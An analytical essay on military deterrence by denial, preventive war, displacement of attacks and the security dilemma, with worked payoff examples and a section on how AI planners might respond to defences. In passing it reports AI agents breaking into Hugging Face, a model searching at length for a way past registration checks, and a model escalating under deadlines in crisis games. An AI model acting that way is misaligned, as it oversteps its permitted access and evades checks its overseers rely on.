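The United States has made denial central to its plans for Asia. The January 2026 National Defense Strategy promises a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, a line of islands running south from Japan that includes Taiwan, according to Breaking Defense. *Department of War Releases National Defense Strategy* (2026) connects this with the Marine Corps' plans for distributed operations, a form of dispersal. The strategy doesn't mention Taiwan, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*. But classified guidance from March 2025 reportedly required the Pentagon to plan its forces around one scenario, denying China a quick seizure of the island.

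The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) also describes a "huge gap" between low-cost drones and missiles and the expensive systems needed to stop them, and calls for "powerful defenses at low cost". In the defense strategy's passage on Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, the department promises to look for cost-effective ways to defeat large missile barrages. Unmanned Airspace's *US National Defense Strategy reinforces commitment to C-UAS/air defence spending* reproduces the passage.

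Work on countering drones began earlier. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2024) summarizes a classified strategy for countering unmanned systems and mentions Replicator 2, a program to protect important bases from small drones. TWZ quotes a commitment to make countering unmanned systems a key part of how the department designs its future forces. In 2025 the government set up a joint task force to coordinate domestic defence against drones, according to Autonomy Global's *Has the Golden Dome Arrived?*.

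These plans concern China, missile barrages and drones, and they treat drones as weapons rather than opponents to deter. The defense strategy calls for adopting AI, but in the passage DefenseScoop (2026) quotes, the purpose is to expand American arms production. None of these public statements deals with an opponent whose software decides whether to attack.

Most of the planned defences would make success less likely for either a human or an AI attacker. The failure to consider AI attackers matters more where a plan relies on fear of losses, because an AI planner that scores only the capture of Taiwan would not have that fear. Planners who assume a human opponent may also expect fewer and less varied attempts than AI agents could make.

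### Autonomous weapons as a tripwire

A defender can also use autonomous weapons to make its resistance more certain. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of uncrewed vessels that will fire on any foreign ship within a set distance. A human enemy is approaching in crewed ships, and the defender has tried to warn it that the blockade is now acting on its own. The outcome depends on whether the weapons work predictably and whether the enemy has understood that they do.

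| | The warning has convinced the enemy | The warning has not convinced the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons work predictably | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| The weapons are unpredictable | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable, because both sides know what will happen if a ship crosses the line. A bluff works only until the enemy doubts it, and may then tempt the enemy to attack. Sacks therefore recommends testing the weapons openly, despite the risk of revealing how they work.

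The framework covers how machines deter people, and Sacks leaves the question of machines that receive such warnings to later research. The decision rule suggests that a tripwire would affect an AI planner differently from a human enemy. A tripwire removes doubt about whether the defender will dare to fire, which matters a great deal to a human. An AI planner with no penalty weight would consider only whether the blockade can stop its ships. If the blockade would sink a few ships and let the rest through, it is a threat of punishment, and making that threat automatic would do nothing to deter such a planner.

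Sacks suggests that unpredictable weapons might deter by themselves, because an enemy may fear what it doesn't know. A calculating agent would probably estimate the odds and might still attack, like the planner that only half believed in the interceptors. A reliable blockade would therefore deter such an agent much more than an unpredictable one. An automatic blockade could also start a fight that nobody wanted.

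### What retaliation is still for

Retaliation can still deter the people who direct AI agents, which helps when denial fails because the software misjudges the defences. Suppose an AI adviser puts the runway raid's chance of success at 60% when it is really 20%. The interceptors then fail as a deterrent because the adviser has underestimated them. But a minister who counts the port at its full value, and sees a 50% chance of losing it, will still refuse, because the raid is worth −48 points even at 60% odds.

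Deterring nuclear attack remains the clearest reason to keep retaliatory forces, and the United States is not giving them up in favor of denial. According to CSIS, the 2026 strategy continues earlier policy in supporting nuclear modernization.

Retaliation works poorly when the principal never chose the attack. OpenAI did not order its agents to break into Hugging Face, so a threat against the company could at most have made it supervise them better. The victim of an attack on a computer network may also not know whom to threaten. Network defenders have to rely much more on closing off access and detecting intruders early.

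A defender that already has forces able to survive a first strike and hit back should therefore keep them, but the spread of AI planners is not in itself a reason to buy more. Extra money will usually do more good if spent on repair crews, spare radars and cheap interceptors, which work whether a person or a machine decides to attack. A country that cannot afford enough of these will still depend on the threat of punishment, which works only if a person in charge on the other side fears it and can stop the agents in time.

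## Can a stronger defence provoke or redirect an attack?

A stronger defence can prompt an attacker to strike earlier or choose another target, and it can alarm a neighbour that had no plans to attack. These risks are rarely a good reason to leave a base undefended, but they affect which defences to build and how fast.

### When the odds are about to fall

Defences take time to build, and an attacker that sees them coming may act before they are ready. Political scientists call this preventive war.

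Suppose the runway planner can raid the base once in the next two years. A raid this year has a 40% chance of success. Success is worth 100 points and failure −20, so a raid this year is worth 40 − 12 = 28 points. The neighbor has ordered interceptors that will arrive next year and cut the chance of success to 10%, so a raid then would be worth −8. Each year before it raids, the planner also gains something from using the bombers elsewhere. A raid ends that gain because it starts a war that keeps the bombers busy.

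| Situation | Raid this year | Raid next year | No raid | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interceptors, quiet year worth 5 | 28 | 33 | 10 | Raid next year |
| Interceptors coming, quiet year worth 5 | 28 | −3 | 10 | Raid this year |
| Interceptors coming, quiet year worth 15 | 28 | 7 | 30 | No raid |

In the second row, the interceptors make the planner attack a year earlier. It was going to attack anyway, although its principal might have changed its mind in the extra year.

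In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon shows how growing strength can also cause a war. In his model, two states share something valuable, such as territory, and the one growing stronger can demand a larger share each year. It may promise not to, but no court can enforce the promise.

Suppose the territory yields 1 point a year and both states value each year at 90% of the one before, so holding all of it forever is worth 10 points. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now. War would reduce its payoff by 2 points, so fighting now is worth 3 points. If its chance of winning falls to 30% next year, fighting then will be worth only 1 point, and its rival will offer it no more than that. Even if the rival gives it the whole territory this year, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points, so the declining state attacks. If its chance falls only to 45%, peace can be worth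 up to 3.25 points, and the two states can avoid war.

In general, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and next year, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year relative to this one.

The two states in this model agree about the odds, so better information would not prevent the war. This is a problem for denial, which depends on the agent judging its chances correctly. An agent that can also predict next year's chances has a reason to attack now, which a less perceptive agent would miss.

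Fearon's argument has some experimental support, at least with people. In the laboratory games in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015), players fought much more often when neither side could commit to a deal. When power was shifting, hiding information from the players made no significant difference.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders went to war with the United States partly because they expected their odds to get worse. In late 1941 their navy had about 70% of the American fleet's tonnage. They expected the ratio to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944, because Congress had approved a large shipbuilding program.

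A shortage of oil left them even less time. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, which cut off most of its oil supply. Morton's *Japan's Decision for War* reports that the head of the government's planning board thought the blockade would bring about Japan's collapse within two years, and that the navy's chief of staff told the Emperor there was enough oil for a year and a half of war. The chief of staff doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time and advised reaching an agreement with the United States. The army disagreed, and on 1 December the government decided to fight.

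The same concern affected the plan of attack. The navy preferred to advance step by step from the Philippines to Borneo, Java, Sumatra and Malaya. The army objected that this would give the Allies time to strengthen their defences before the Japanese arrived. The two services agreed to attack the Philippines and Malaya at the same time.

Japan in 1941 is an imperfect example of a defence provoking an attack, because American warships could attack as well as defend and the United States had also imposed an oil embargo. In the table's terms, the shipbuilding lowered the value of attacking later, while the embargo lowered the value of not attacking at all. The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from China, which the Japanese army refused to consider. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, rejects the theory that Roosevelt deliberately goaded Japan into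 war. The case is good evidence that leaders will attack at poor odds if they expect the odds to worsen and find waiting intolerable.

### Building quickly, quietly or slowly

If building defences gives an attacker a reason to strike before they are ready, the obvious answer is to finish them before anyone can attack. For example, if interceptors arrive over a weekend, the attacker doesn't have a year in which to act.

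But a rapid change that the attacker foresees is the most dangerous kind. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that war follows when power shifts far and fast relative to how much fighting would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, an expected shift in power of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause it, provided that both sides care a lot about the future. Strengthening a defence quickly therefore helps only if the attacker can't respond in time.

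Secrecy has a similar drawback. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that a state able to build up its forces unseen will be tempted to do so, and that rivals who know this may strike without conclusive evidence. In the table, waiting is worth 33 points to the planner if no interceptors are coming and 10 if they are. The planner should therefore attack this year if it thinks the chance that the neighbor is secretly buying interceptors is above about 22%. A neighbor that has given no cause for suspicion can safely build in secret and reveal the interceptors when they are ready, but one with a reputation for surprises may not be able to.

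A defender can also build up its defences slowly. Each percentage point in the odds of success is worth 1.2 points to the planner. If its orders ran for many years and each quiet year was worth 5 points, it would keep postponing the raid as long as its odds fell by no more than about 4 percentage points a year. After six years its odds would be below the 17% threshold and it would no longer want to attack. But the base would be poorly defended for most of that time, so this suits a defender that doesn't expect trouble soon.

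Making peace more valuable can also prevent an attack. In the last row of the table, each quiet year is worth 15 points and the planner never attacks. Trade or a settlement of the dispute can make peace more valuable to a government, but not to a planner that scores only hours of runway closure. This remedy therefore has the same weakness as punishment, and the defender will usually do better to offer trade or a settlement to the planner's principal.

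Whether AI agents are more likely than people to attack early depends on how far ahead they look. Unlike an agent scored on a single raid, one planning a whole campaign has reason to consider the next year, and it may be able to estimate from satellite images when the interceptors will be ready. It also won't delay an unpleasant decision in the hope that circumstances will improve, as a cabinet might.

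The closest evidence comes from Payne's crisis games, in which GPT-5.2 escalated much further under a deadline, though Claude did not. Those deadlines came from the rules of the game rather than from a rival's growing defences, so the results are weak evidence about preventive attacks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to the race to build superintelligent AI, and argues that a state may attack before its rival builds it. The argument is about governments, and the paper does not test it.

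### Moving to another target or method

An agent that expects to fail at one attack may try a different one. If interceptors make the runways too hard to close, the planner may send the bombers against a fuel depot or try to shut the base down by breaking into its computer network.

People sometimes switch targets or methods when a defence gets stronger, though less often than one might expect. After airports started screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. The results for ordinary crime are more encouraging. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Crime moved elsewhere in about 26% of the comparisons, and in about 27% it also fell in places or categories that the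 project didn't cover. When crime moved to another place, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

Governments also change methods in response to defences. When the United States and the Soviet Union developed defences against ballistic missiles, each responded to the other's with decoys and missiles that carried several warheads. Patt and Clark, in *Six Reasons the Pentagon Should Retire Deterrence by Denial*, point out that China continues to change the situation in the South and East China Seas through "gray-zone" activities, or pressure short of open war. This is weak evidence of displacement, because China might have used the same methods if nobody had tried to deny it anything larger. If denial did push China from invasion to harassment, it succeeded in preventing the more serious attack.

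A stronger defence should therefore be judged by the total expected harm, not by whether the attacker finds another target. Suppose that losing the runways would do 100 points of damage by the neighbor's own measure, and that the raid has an 80% chance of success. The expected harm is 80. If interceptors make the planner attack a fuel depot instead, with a 70% chance of doing 50 points of damage, the expected harm falls to 35. But if the planner chooses a power station that also supplies the city's hospitals, with a 60% chance of doing 200 points of damage, the expected harm rises to 120, even though this attack is worth less to the planner than the raid on the runways.

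A defender should therefore ask what the agent would attack instead before it strengthens any one target, and it may need to protect the power station first. Measures that work against many attacks, such as spare generators and repair crews, are less likely to push the agent toward a worse attack.

AI agents probably switch methods more readily than people. A burglar who can pick locks may know nothing about computer fraud, and an armed group needs time to learn a new kind of attack. A language model agent already has some knowledge of many methods and can try them with little effort. In two earlier examples that support this point, Claude Mythos 5 searched at length for a way past registration checks, and KataGo's opponent found a new variation of its attack after KataGo was retrained.

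Whether a planner switches targets depends on its objective. A planner that scores only the closure of one base's runways gains nothing by bombing a fuel depot unless that helps keep the runways closed. A broader goal, such as weakening the neighbor's air force, gives it many more targets. If its score also leaves out harm to civilians, it has no reason to avoid the power station, whereas a government might fear the reaction abroad. These points are inferred from how such planners choose, as the evidence from Mythos 5 and KataGo concerns methods rather than targets.

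### Defences that look like preparations for attack

A state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and everyone may end up in more danger, a problem known as the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma nearly disappears if defensive weapons are at least as effective as offensive ones and other states can tell the two apart. States that want only security can then recognize each other, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons.

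Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. Fortifications are the clearest example. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could only shoot at planes that came within range, but they covered the Egyptian army when it attacked Israel in 1973. Even forts can help an aggressor. Germany's western fortifications in the 1930s made it harder for France to intervene while Germany expanded elsewhere.

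Although it is defensive, a missile shield can be far more useful to a state that attacks first than to one that is attacked. Suppose two states each have 100 nuclear missiles, and one builds a shield that can stop 10. If the other state attacks first with everything it has, 90 missiles get through. But if the state with the shield attacks first and destroys 90 of the other's missiles on the ground, its shield can stop the 10 that remain. Building a shield can also give the other state a reason to act soon, while its threat of retaliation still works.

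Interceptors around missile silos help a state keep its ability to retaliate, while interceptors around cities can make retaliation against it less effective. Some supporters of arms control therefore opposed defences for cities but accepted them for missile fields. America's planned Golden Dome will worry other nuclear powers more if they think it could stop whatever forces survived an American strike.

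Drones are dual-use because a small drone with an explosive charge can ram either another drone or a parked aircraft, and a factory that makes interceptors may be able to switch to attack drones. Range is the most useful guide to whether a drone threatens the other side. An interceptor that flies 20 kilometers and depends on a radar beside its base is no danger to an airfield 200 kilometers away. Even dispersing aircraft can look threatening if done suddenly in a crisis, because a state about to attack would also move its aircraft out of reach of retaliation.

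Plans to deny an enemy victory by destroying its forces quickly are harder to justify as purely defensive. War on the Rocks' *Kill ’Em All?* discusses proposals to be ready to destroy hundreds of Chinese vessels within days, and warns that they could backfire. Missiles that can sink an invasion fleet at sea may also be able to sink it in port, which gives both sides a reason to fire first.

In Fearon's model, that temptation becomes too strong when the advantage of attacking first is greater than the combined damage war would do to both sides. Suppose that a state has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if its rival does, and that war would do each of them damage worth a tenth of what they are disputing. The advantage of attacking first is 30 points and the combined damage is 20, so no division of the prize can keep both of them from attacking. If hardened shelters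 reduce the advantage to 15 points, a stable peace is possible again. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself, but it does leave less room for agreement. Shelters, spare radars and repair crews reduce the advantage without threatening anyone.

Choosing only such measures can weaken a state's defence. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* points out that a state must often make itself more vulnerable to prove its peaceful motives. The neighbor with the runways could reassure its rival by giving up the missiles that can reach the rival's airfields, but those missiles might be the best way to stop a second wave of bombers.

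The runway planner does not fear for its own safety, so a neighbor's shield would provoke it only if the shield affected its score. The greater risk comes from AI advisers that governments ask to assess a neighbor's new weapons. An adviser that judges every weapon by the worst it could do might count interceptor drones as attack drones and give no weight to assurances that a diplomat would believe. With good data on range and location, though, it might classify them more accurately than a nervous general staff would. These are predictions, not test results. A defender can make an accurate classification more likely by keeping its interceptors away from the border and letting the other side see how far they fly.
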